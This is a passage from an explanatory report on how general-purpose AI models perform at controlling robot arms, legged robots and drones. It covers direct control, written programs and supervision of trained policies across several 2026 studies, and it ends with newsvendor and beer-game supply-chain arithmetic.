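5. The software sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target, perhaps 20 mm.

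Engineers call the calculation in step 3 inverse kinematics, and it is pure geometry. For a flat arm with two 30 cm segments, the bend at the elbow follows from the distance between the shoulder and the target:

distance² = 30² + 30² + 2 × 30 × 30 × cos(bend)

A target 50 cm away gives a cosine of 0.39, so the elbow bends by 67°. At 60 cm the arm is straight. Beyond that the equation has no solution, and the program rejects the target. RoboDojo's arms have six joints and need more equations, but the calculation still uses no data from robot recordings.

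The model has to do the rest without depth measurements, judging from flat images how far away the scissors are, which way to turn the gripper and whether the last grasp worked.

### First place with an uneven profile

Zhang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, for 2,100 trials in total. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 public robot policies. Two other language models did much worse with the same software. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92%, though DeepSeek-Flash had only 10 trials per task.

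| Group of tasks | Example | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes and objects | Folding clothes | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | Inserting tubes into a rack | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long sequences | Putting bottles into a bin | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | Repeating a sorting sequence | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open instructions | Completing an equation | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average of the five groups | | 22.48% | 19.34% |

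Astra's first place depends on how RoboDojo weights its five groups, which it counts equally. Astra's lead comes entirely from the open instructions. Over the other four groups, DM0.5 averages 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. A company that wants a robot for one fixed assembly step would care about those four groups and might give the open instructions no weight.

Results on individual tasks differ even more. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, and no public policy did so in more than 5%. In a mah-jong task, where the robot has to flip a tile and push it into a row, Astra never succeeded, while the best policy succeeded in 90% of trials. Nearly every system failed to plug in a charger, the task closest to fitting a cable in the battery factory. Even with partial credit, Astra scored 0 out of 100 and the four strongest policies scored 4 or less.

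The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the robot policies received only the instruction, while the language models also received text from RoboDojo's documentation. This text described each task and how the benchmark scores it, for example that an object must rise at least 10 cm. GPT-5.5 got the same text and almost always failed, so the text can't account for most of Astra's success, but it could easily account for Astra's lead of three percentage points over DM0.5.

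### The same model with better software

Some of Astra's clumsiness came from the software around it. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed the rest one piece at a time, using 111 trials covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they are higher than success rates.

| Software, each row adding to the one before | Overall score | Precision score | Success rate |
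|---|---|---|---|
| Official RoboDojo software | 29.7 | 12.7 | 22.5% |
| All earlier images stay in the model's context | 34.7 | 9.4 | 27.1% |
| Every movement stops after 0.8 seconds for a new look | 38.0 | 25.0 | 31.0% |
| Finger positions and forces from the gripper | 39.8 | 19.7 | 33.3% |
| Depth estimated from the colour images | 42.4 | 20.6 | 35.4% |
| Model may calculate coordinates in code, no limit of 100 turns | 50.3 | 29.1 | 43.3% |

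Stopping each movement early helped because the path-planning program occasionally sent the arm on a wild swing across the table. The official software let the swing finish before showing the model anything. Estimated depth reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 trials. The estimates were off by tens of centimetres but mostly put near and far surfaces in the right order, which seems to have been enough.

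The precision column is too noisy to compare row by row because it covers only eight tasks with few trials each. Its overall rise is more believable, and the last value is above DM0.5's 24.8 on the public leaderboard, although DM0.5's score comes from the full set of trials. The improvements also raised model fees, from $3.76 per trial with only the full image history to at least $12.53 with the final software.

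A low score on a robot task is weak evidence of what a model can't do, because the score also depends on the cameras, planner and memory used with the model. Two models' scores are comparable only if all of these are the same.

### Memory, touch and awkward shapes

Other benchmarks show a similar split between deciding and moving. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 simulated trials of tasks that require memory of earlier events, such as counting repetitions or finding a hidden object. The best leaderboard entry, a policy trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations, reached 60.8%. The simulator paused while the model generated its response, so the trials did not test tasks where objects keep moving during that time, as they would on a conveyor belt.

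Zhou, Hou and colleagues built a framework called GPT-GEAR and tested Astra on five benchmarks (*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, 2026). On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, layout, camera angle and wording of familiar tasks, Astra succeeded in 83.5% of trials, close to the 83.9% reported for the robot policy π0.5. For this test, Astra had demonstrations of the tasks in its context, so the result isn't zero-shot (achieved without examples). It could also check with the simulator whether it had finished, which a factory robot can't do.

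On a humanoid with jointed fingers instead of grippers, Astra scored 19%, while a policy trained on robot data scored 60.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because a hand has many more joints to coordinate than a gripper, but their results can't confirm it.

They then wrote 36 scenes in which the goal is obvious but the movement is awkward. The robot has to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, stand a book upright in a slot, or lift a mango past a vase without knocking the vase over. Astra succeeded zero-shot in 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1%). It often reached the right object and then chose a movement that blocked the next one.

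Astra apparently makes better use of touch data written as numbers than shown as images. In tasks such as inserting a plug, it succeeded in 14% of trials with cameras alone and in 30% when it also received touch-sensor images of the pressed fingertip. Success rose to 50% when the software instead wrote out the measured forces as numbers in text, even though the sensors recorded the same contact in both cases. This is what one would expect if Astra's skill comes from reasoning over text and numbers.

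### When a demonstration helps

Showing the model an example improved its success in GPT-GEAR and lowered it in the RoboDojo study. Both teams took the example from a different version of the same task, so the model couldn't simply replay it.

| Study | What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus, 50 trials each | No demonstration | 64% |
| | First and last image only | 46% |
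| | Sequence of images | 64% |
| | Written steps | 78% |
| | Images and recorded arm movements | 82% |
| | Images, movements and written steps | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues, RoboDojo, 340 trials each | No demonstration | 22.9% |
| | Images and gripper positions | 17.9% |
| | The same movements described in text | 12.9% |

Chance may account for part of the disagreement. In the RoboDojo study, a demonstration given as images and positions turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If the demonstration made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The text version turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, a split that chance is much less likely to produce.

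Neither team isolated the cause experimentally, but the kind of difficulty probably matters most. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, Astra kept trying to grasp a mug from above while an open microwave door was in the way, and a recorded movement showed it another angle. An example can supply a missing approach in a few lines, but not the accuracy that many RoboDojo tasks demand. On the 15 tasks that Astra had never solved in the matched trials, it succeeded in 2 of 150 attempts when given image demonstrations.

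When Wang and colleagues gave Astra a demonstration of the mah-jong task, it copied a step it had never found alone, flipping the tile with one arm and passing it to the other. But it then knocked over the row of tiles while pushing the last one into place, and again scored 0. In GPT-GEAR's own result on RoboDojo, Astra reached 26.9% with full demonstrations and different software, only a little above the 22.5% it had achieved without demonstrations.

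The difference in coordinates is another likely cause. The RoboDojo software takes absolute positions on the table, so the positions in an example are wrong once the objects have moved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied some of them. GPT-GEAR takes displacements from the gripper's current position, so an instruction to tilt the gripper and move five centimetres forward stays useful when the mug is somewhere else. Wang and colleagues used absolute positions but told the model not to copy them, and their demonstrations made no clear difference, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

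### Results on real arms

Simulated objects don't sag, slip or break as real ones do. Zhang and colleagues halted their hardware trials because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the 33 trials they kept, Astra fully succeeded only once, at stacking bowls. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports much more encouraging results. Using Piper arms, the same make as in most of those 33 trials, Astra folded a towel into quarters and stacked towel rolls into a pyramid. But the paper gives only one or two runs per task, so it shows that Astra can do these tasks but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed.

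In GPT-GEAR's hardware test, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 zero-shot trials. It placed a block in a bowl every time but never grasped a mango that was longer than its gripper's maximum opening. Once, while rearranging fruit and vegetables, it knocked over the shelf. With one demonstration of a similar task, it succeeded in 20 of 25 trials.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, got the best results by giving Astra more resources: a depth camera, the ability to write its own programs during the task and up to two hours per trial. Astra succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task set-ups. The exception was folding both ends of a towel at once, which it managed in 3 of 5 trials. It built a pyramid of blocks from a picture in all 10 trials and threw an object at a target successfully in 9 of 10.

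Assembling eight parts into four pairs took 37 minutes on average and cost about $17 in model fees. In one 49-minute run, the model spent 68% of the time reasoning, and the arms moved for 24%. Jia and colleagues later let Astra send several steps at once and reuse its measurements, which cut the average assembly time to under 8 minutes.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), from Robocurve, an organisation that tests AI on robots, compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks. It used the same make of arm as Jia and colleagues. Each model ran every task 20 times at each of its settings, with a tighter limit of 40 actions per trial.

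| Study | Set-up | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Colour cameras, trials halted after damage | 1 success in 33 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Colour cameras | 10 of 25, or 20 of 25 with a demonstration |
| Jia and colleagues | Depth camera, own programs, up to 120 minutes | 64 of 70 |
| Leet and colleagues | Colour cameras, at most 40 actions | Average of 42.5%, with partial credit |

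The tasks also differ, so it's impossible to tell from the table which difference matters most. The table does show that a single figure for "Astra on real robots" would mean little.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score in Robocurve's comparison, 48.4%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 0.13 points behind. The scores include credit for partly completed tasks. A robot that puts two of three objects into a safe gets 50% for the trial, even if it later takes them out. Full success was common at some tasks and absent at others. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, but no model ever stood both bottles upright.

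GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, although it was also one of the models being tested. It ranked two models from competing companies above itself, so obvious bias in its own favour seems unlikely. It could still misread a grasp or a half-closed lid, and having humans grade a sample would show how often it does.

Leet and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the record scores and found that performance doubled every 53.9 days. Resampling the trials gave a range of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The fit covers only models released from July to October 2026, and the trend can't continue for long, because one more doubling would take the best score to 97% and the next would exceed the maximum. Speed and cost have no such ceiling. Over about two months, the best rate rose from 12 completed stages an hour to 54, and the lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38, though no single model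 achieved both. Gemini 4 Argon was so slow that the robot arms sometimes overheated while holding a pose until the next command.

### Robot scores and the general index

If the correlation version of the single-axis claim is right, models that rank high on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score combining many computer-based benchmarks, should also be better at moving robot arms. None of these robot comparisons included Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, the two models that fix the index's scale at 130 and 150.

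The index's formula can still show how large a gap in general ability the RoboDojo results would imply. Because it links success to ability by an S-shaped curve, the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line as ability increases:

ln(success ÷ failure) = steepness × (ability − difficulty)

For GPT-5.5 the left side is ln(0.0088 ÷ 0.9912) = −4.72, and for Astra it is ln(0.2248 ÷ 0.7752) = −1.24. The difference is 3.5. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, the two models would have to be 35 index points apart to produce that difference, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If GPT-5.5 and Astra were 10 points apart, RoboDojo's steepness would have to be 0.35.

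The formula allows a curve this steep because it gives each benchmark its own steepness. But some steepness will fit any gap between two models, so the curve would look the same whether robot control depends strongly on general ability or on a separate skill that Astra has and GPT-5.5 lacks.

Comparing more models would help, but the order of the models in the available comparisons already fits poorly with a single scale. In the test by Leet and colleagues, the inexpensive Gemini 3.8 Flash was in the stronger group, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in the weaker one. Jia and colleagues gave both of those weaker models a depth camera, code and plenty of time to assemble two pairs of parts, and each succeeded in 5 of 5 trials, as Astra did. When limited to 40 actions, both ran out, Opus 5 because it needed nearly seven actions to position its gripper, and Sol because it closed the gripper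 on nothing in 64% of attempts.

Correlating index values with Robocurve's nine scores would be worth doing, but nine models are too few to settle much. If the correlation came out at 0.7, about the typical figure for two computer-based benchmarks, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Transfer, a threshold or robot data in training

Astra does best on tasks that depend on symbols, rules and written quantities, as we would expect if general ability carried over to movement. Transfer would also explain why it can operate several makes of arm that nobody trained it on for these tests. But none of the studies compared models that differed only in their training on mathematics or code.

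The closest available test of whether reasoning improves movement is to vary how long a model reasons without changing its parameters. In Robocurve's test, Opus 5.5 improved from 38.2% at high reasoning effort to 48.3% at extra-high. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Astra's RoboDojo score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 38.0 at medium, but was about the same at high effort (37.4). Longer reasoning can therefore improve movement, though sometimes only up to a point, and a model that reasons well may still have learned about robots from robot data.

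The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra may reflect gradual improvement rather than a threshold of ability below which nothing works. When a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, small gains in each step multiply. With ten independent steps, raising the reliability of each from 62% to 86% lifts the success rate from 0.8% to 22%. RoboDojo's simplest task, picking up a named object, supports this reading. GPT-5.5 scored 20 and DeepSeek-Flash 30, against 84 for Astra, so the older models already had some ability. The share of grasps that close on nothing also differs much less than the overall results, at 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 32% and 39% for Astra and two other strong models.

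That arithmetic explains how a moderate improvement can look sudden, but not where the improvement came from. Robot data in training is a serious possibility, and Jia and colleagues showed that a small amount might be enough. They trained Qwen3.6, an openly available model, on 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra. Its success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5% on VLA-Arena, a benchmark whose test tasks were not in that training. They left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so it could apparently already see well enough and mainly lacked a procedure for using the arm. Any large AI company could easily produce a few thousand such runs.

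Some evidence counts against the simplest form of this suspicion, that OpenAI trained Astra on RoboDojo itself. Astra fails every time at some tasks that trained policies complete in 59% or 90% of trials, which a model that had learned from RoboDojo's recordings should not do. Astra also does not seem to replay memorised positions. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it could already pick up the object and reversed the coordinate axes, which would send memorised movements the wrong way. It still succeeded in four. In one of those, after receiving a wrist-camera image, it wrote that it had mistaken forward for back. However, the software showed it the reversed limits for each axis, which was a clue to the change.

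None of this rules out training on other robots, on simulated arms or on exercises in judging distance from images. Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, and Zhang and colleagues call contamination by material related to the benchmark "unquantified rather than ruled out". The simultaneous progress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have come from either better general understanding of images or robot data that each company added.

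Someone who only wants to forecast whether next year's general-purpose models will handle robot arms better can use the recent trend, whatever its cause. But inferring skill with robots from scores in mathematics and code depends on transfer, and checking for transfer requires knowing what OpenAI put into the training. A useful disclosure would cover robot recordings, simulated robots, and practice problems about space and contact. If OpenAI denied using only the recordings, it could still have used the other two.

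## Controlling robots through code, trained policies and other tools

A general-purpose model that controls a robot directly has to choose every movement while the robot waits. It can avoid this by writing a program to control the robot, or by giving orders to a policy that has already learned to move. This is similar to how a company director who can't weld gets a factory built, so these methods test the substitution version of the single-axis claim more directly.

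### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve models from five developers the same robots to control by different methods. For example, to keep a four-legged robot on its feet under direct control, the model reads the joint angles, picks a force for each of the twelve motors, and repeats. It can instead write a controller, a short Python program that does this calculation many times a second. With reinforcement learning, the model writes a formula that rewards staying upright, and a separate neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator to earn that reward. In the fourth method, the model commands a pretrained policy, which can already walk and needs only a speed and a direction.

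| Method | Legged robots | Robot arm in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One model kept the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't stand it up | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed |
| Writing a controller | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Newer models trained better policies in four hours, but none for standing a humanoid up | Not tested |
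| Commanding a pretrained policy | Best score of 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks | Far better than direct control |

Average scores across all robots and tasks except navigation ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. These averages combine all methods, and the same model can look weak with one method and strong with another. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor in any attempt.

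The researchers paused the simulated physics while a model chose each command for a legged robot, so speed doesn't explain that failure. Balancing takes a command about every 12 milliseconds, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A real robot can't be paused, so one that had begun to tip would hit the floor before the next command arrived.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, is no closer to balancing a robot in real time. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), it planned a simulated humanoid's whole-body motion by supplying 1,625 consistent numbers for every half second, which a trained controller turned into joint movements. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model at an average of 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes, and the robot still stopped 6.5 metres short of its goal. A specialised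 planner reached the goal in 13 seconds. But when Astra only had to choose actions and a pretrained whole-body controller produced the motion, it succeeded in 50 of 60 simulated trials, ten for each of six tasks such as picking things up and handing them over.

Small tools can improve performance more than a new generation of models. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor on the gripper's camera image, which they could move to any point to ask what was there and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate with the arm rose from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. For navigation, adding the robot's compass heading as text helped every model, while coloured depth maps made little difference or slightly worsened performance.

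### Programs that run without the model

If a model writes the program before the robot moves, the model's slowness no longer matters during the movement. Roboticists call this approach code as policies. The program usually calls ready-made functions, which can contain much of the skill. If one function grasps a cube and lifts it, the model has little to do except put the steps in order.

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these functions contribute by removing them. They tested twelve models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task at each level of help. Success fell steadily as they replaced the convenient functions with basic ones for finding objects in an image or calculating joint angles. Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs from the same basic functions and succeeded in 88.5% of trials, a rate no model matched at the first attempt.

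That comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run and debug their programs before the test. The models did better once they could see what their programs had done and revise them. One such system equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. It received a text description of what had changed after each attempt, had a library of functions saved from earlier successes and worked with nine candidate programs at a time. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

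The best results on real robot arms come from the ACE-CaP Team's *ACE-CaP-0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each of eight tasks, ran it on a two-armed robot and revised it based on what went wrong. The model could also ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the task by hand, or test part of the program in a simulator. The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times without the model. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%), and average times for the tasks ranged from 1 to 2.25 minutes.

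One task was plugging in a charger, which nearly every system had failed to do in the RoboDojo simulation. The program succeeded all 30 times. The ACE-CaP Team also developed charger programs with other kinds of help, which shows how much the result depended on people.

| Help during development | Successes in 30 trials | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 | 5.9 hours |
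| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 22 | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and hand-guided demonstrations on request | 26 | 3.7 hours |
| The same advice and demonstrations, all given at the start | 16 | 7.2 hours |
| Advice, demonstrations and a simulator on request | 30 | 2.6 hours |
| Demonstrations at the start, then all refinement in a simulator | 0 | 3.5 hours |

Each row comes from a single development run. The 30 trials measure how reliable that run's program was, but another run with the same help might have produced a better or worse program. The program that scored zero couldn't grasp the plug, probably because the simulated camera images were cleaner than real ones and the simulated depth sensor lacked the real sensor's blind spots at close range.

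Freezing the program also answers two of the objections that *CaPtain* (2026) raises to code-writing agents: calling a leading model in every trial is expensive, and such a model can't run on the robot's own computer. *CaPtain* also criticizes these agents for leaving the physical handling of objects to components they can't improve. That is still partly true of the frozen programs, which rely on perception and control software that came with the set-up. They also need a person to reset the scene, up to ten times per task.

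### When a supervisor improves a policy

A general-purpose model can also supervise a trained policy and step in when it goes wrong. Berman and colleagues tried this with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model for robot arms. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the supervising model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

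Supervising MolmoAct helped on three new tasks that it never completed alone. Several models completed some of the trials, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Each model had only 36 trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The same supervisor can harm a strong policy and help a weak one. Suppose it rescues 30% of the trials that a policy would have failed and spoils 10% of those it would have completed. A policy that would succeed in 90 trials out of 100 gains 3 successes and loses 9, ending with 84. A policy that would succeed in only 20 gains 24 and loses 2, ending with 42.

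Later studies with Astra fit this pattern. The Galbot Team paired Astra with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's policy, on three simulated benchmarks. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) paired Astra with π0.5 and with a stronger policy, InternW0-Δ, in 510 trials covering 26 tasks.

| Benchmark and policy | Policy alone | Astra alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
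| RoboDojo (ten tasks), π0.5 | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab (ten tasks), π0.5 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa (15 tasks), π0.5 | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| EBench, π0.5 | 41% | 47% | 53% |
| EBench, InternW0-Δ | 49% | 47% | 56% |

The combination beat the policy alone every time, and on EBench the weaker policy gained more. The RoboDojo result probably overstates the usual benefit because the Galbot Team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 does badly. The 16% also comes from published results rather than the same trials.

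In the RoboDojo trials, 85.6% of the control steps followed π0.5's proposals, and Astra produced or corrected the other 14.4%. These shares don't measure how much each model contributed to the success, because a few corrected steps can point the gripper at the right object and allow π0.5 to finish the task. In RoboLab's mostly simple pick-and-place tasks, Astra could already plan the movements well and π0.5 had no training on the tasks, so π0.5's proposals were often a distraction.

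A supervising model also has to detect when the policy would do better alone. On two RoboCasa tasks, placing a coffee mug and washing lettuce, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials by itself, while Astra failed all 10 with or without π0.5. On EBench, Yao and colleagues found that Astra handed most of the work to the policy even on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds. Astra also couldn't tell the policy which step to do next, because the policy always received the original instruction. When Astra took back control, it often moved one arm and sent no command to the arm holding an object, which sometimes caused that arm to drop it.

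These mistakes lowered the average success rate by several percentage points. Using whichever of Astra and π0.5 did better on each EBench task would have given an average success rate of 56%, compared with the 53% they achieved together. With InternW0-Δ in place of π0.5, the figures are 61% and 56%. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results slightly inflates the first figure in each pair, but a perfect supervisor could also do better than either part alone on a single task. On the four tasks that need high precision, such as putting a peg in a hole, Astra succeeded in 11% of trials, π0.5 in 18%, and the two together in 8%.

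### A robot dog and a drone

Most of these tests start with a robot that is already connected and working. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) also tested getting the robot to that point. Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, had a day to make an unfamiliar robot dog fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work without it. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and eventually got a hint from the organisers.

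In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7's times are averages over three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that everyone completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
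| Time for all five tasks compared | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Programmed the robot to retrieve the ball | No | No | No |

Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the faster of the two human teams. With only two teams, both made up of beginners, this doesn't show how it compares with roboticists. The work it did quickly was also cognitive, such as finding the right way to connect, reading the sensors and writing a program to spot the ball. The robot came already able to walk, and nobody asked Opus 4.7 to write the code for walking.

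Opus 4.7 failed at moving an object with care. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People steering by hand could bring it back after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and adjusted the next push. The human teams' programs failed too, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

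Berman and colleagues had similar trouble with the same kind of robot in an office, where no model could steer it around one loop of the corridors using vision alone. In one run, Opus 4.6 judged that a bin was safely to the left, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* used a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, divided the job into five steps: building a 3D map from video, finding the drone's position on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. It tested 15 models in simulation against programs its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Over ten runs, Claude Fable 5 matched those programs on four of the five steps at its best, but only three on average. The best mapping score was about 47% of the staff's.

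On a real drone, Fable 5 recognised and followed people better than the staff's programs did. But errors in its map carried over into the next two steps, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect the whole job to become feasible suddenly once a model can do the mapping. That is plausible, but all the steps also have to succeed in the same run. If each of five independent steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 33% of the time.

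### Every connected robot as a tool

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks that controlling robots with a model in the cloud could spread ability much faster than robotics normally does. Most robots today run software adapted to one kind of machine, so improvements reach them one design at a time. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) points out that a cloud model needs only access to a robot's sensors and motors. A software update could provide that access without new parts or a new onboard computer, and the same model could then operate a car or a factory arm. Each later improvement to the model would reach all these machines at once.

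Amelia Michael makes a related argument in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. She accepts that new general-purpose models have so far done little for robotics, because small vision-language models already recognise objects and understand commands well enough for current robot policies. But she argues that a sufficiently capable model might control robots itself, probably by directing policies that handle the fast movements. It might also help to train much better policies, by building realistic simulators, extracting movements from existing videos or inventing new training methods. If that worked without much new robot data, a forecast based on how quickly companies collect such data would be too slow.

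The evidence on simulators is mixed. The charger program that Opus 5.5 refined entirely in simulation failed every time on the real robot. But The Decoder reports that a small coding model Fu and colleagues trained in simulation succeeded in 76% of trials on a real arm. Its programs received object positions from other software instead of processing camera images themselves, so differences between simulated and real images mattered much less. Simulators may therefore be good enough for learning to handle objects well before they are good enough for learning to recognize them.

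Michael sees a real possibility that progress will still depend on slowly collecting real robot data. As evidence, she notes that coding agents haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics. She also thinks ordinary robot training might succeed first, which would make help from general-purpose models largely irrelevant.

Isola says latency and reliability are the main limits on his proposal, though he expects engineers to overcome them. He also concedes that robots controlled by a language model still perform far worse than dedicated systems. Latency matters most for a robot that has to balance and least for an arm bolted to a bench, which can wait for its next command. The model can avoid much of the delay by writing a program in advance or commanding a pretrained policy, but then the robot can do only what the program or policy allows.

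Fast diffusion is also limited to machines that already exist. A software update could give a robot arm in the battery factory a new job overnight, if its gripper fits the part and its maker allows outside control, but it couldn't supply a robot for pulling cable through a trench if no one had built one.

### Transfer, or getting the skill from elsewhere

Under the correlation version of the claim, models with higher general ability should also be better at using robots. Newer models scored higher overall in *Claude plays robotics*, but the models' ranking changed with the method. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good policy for a pinball-like game, although it did poorly at the same game by other methods. Mythos Preview led overall but was not the best supervisor. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides general ability, so the overall rise is modest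 support for the claim at best.

The evidence for transfer is stronger for programming robots than for moving them. Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the gains to more general scaling. If so, Opus 4.7's speed in Project Fetch does show transfer, but between similar tasks, from writing other software to writing robot software. Transfer to movement would require the model itself to produce better movements, but when Astra works with π0.5, a policy trained on robot data produces most of the movement. More reasoning also made little difference to most of the models Berman and colleagues tested. The exception was navigation, where Mythos Preview's score rose from 40 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the highest.

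The substitution version holds up best because it doesn't require the model to have the missing skill. Opus 5.5 couldn't have balanced a humanoid or plugged in a charger from its knowledge of text alone, but with a few hours, a robot and a person to demonstrate, it produced a program that plugged in the charger 30 times out of 30. A forecast based on this version has to count the time, money and help it allows. The ACE-CaP Team did not test whether the program works with a different plug or socket. If a battery factory had 200 kinds of connector and each needed its own program, producing them at 2.6 hours each would take 520 hours, or about three weeks of continuous work on one robot with someone there to reset it.

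## Running a supply chain

A robot that can plug in every connector can't do so until the connectors arrive. Someone has to forecast how many the factory will need, decide how many to order and when, choose a supplier, and deal with late or faulty deliveries. Forecasting and ordering are almost purely cognitive tasks. Choosing a supplier and dealing with delivery problems also depend on what other companies will agree to and what they have in stock.

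### The arithmetic of a single order

The simplest ordering decision has an exact solution. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one, and can't sell the leftovers tomorrow. The newsvendor rule gives the best quantity, Q:

probability that demand is at most Q = cost of one unit short ÷ (cost of one unit short + cost of one left over)

Suppose a shop buys an item for $4, sells it for $10 and gets $2 for each one left over. Each missed sale costs the shop $6 in profit, and each leftover item costs it $2, so the right-hand side is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the shop should order 175.

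The rule comes from asking whether to buy one more unit, which earns $6 if a customer wants it and loses $2 if nobody does. Buying it is profitable on average as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%. That chance falls to 25% at 175 units.

Ordering 150, the average demand, would bring an average profit of $800, and ordering 175 would raise this to $825. The shop would gain more from a better forecast. If it could narrow demand down to between 140 and 160, it would order 155 and earn an average of $885, close to the $900 possible with perfect foresight. A spreadsheet can apply the ordering rule, so a cleverer planner can add more by improving the forecast.

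### How a small change grows along a chain

The newsvendor rule assumes that the goods arrive and that the seller knows roughly what customers want. Most companies in a supply chain see only the orders from the next company along, and they wait weeks for goods. Management students learn the effects through the beer game, an exercise from the 1960s that John Sterman used in a 1989 experiment on how people misjudge delayed feedback.

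A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each place one order a week with the next company up the chain (the factory orders from its own brewery). They pay for every keg in stock and every keg they owe, and try to keep the whole chain's costs low. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the classic version, customers want 4 kegs a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

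To see how this doubling grows, suppose orders arrive immediately and each player tries to hold one week's stock, judging by the latest order. When customers first ask for 8 kegs, the retailer orders 12, with 8 to replace what it sells and 4 to raise its stock.

| | Order in the week demand rises to 8 | Order one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 12 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 20 | 4 |
| Distributor | 36 | 0 |
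| Factory | 68 | 0 |

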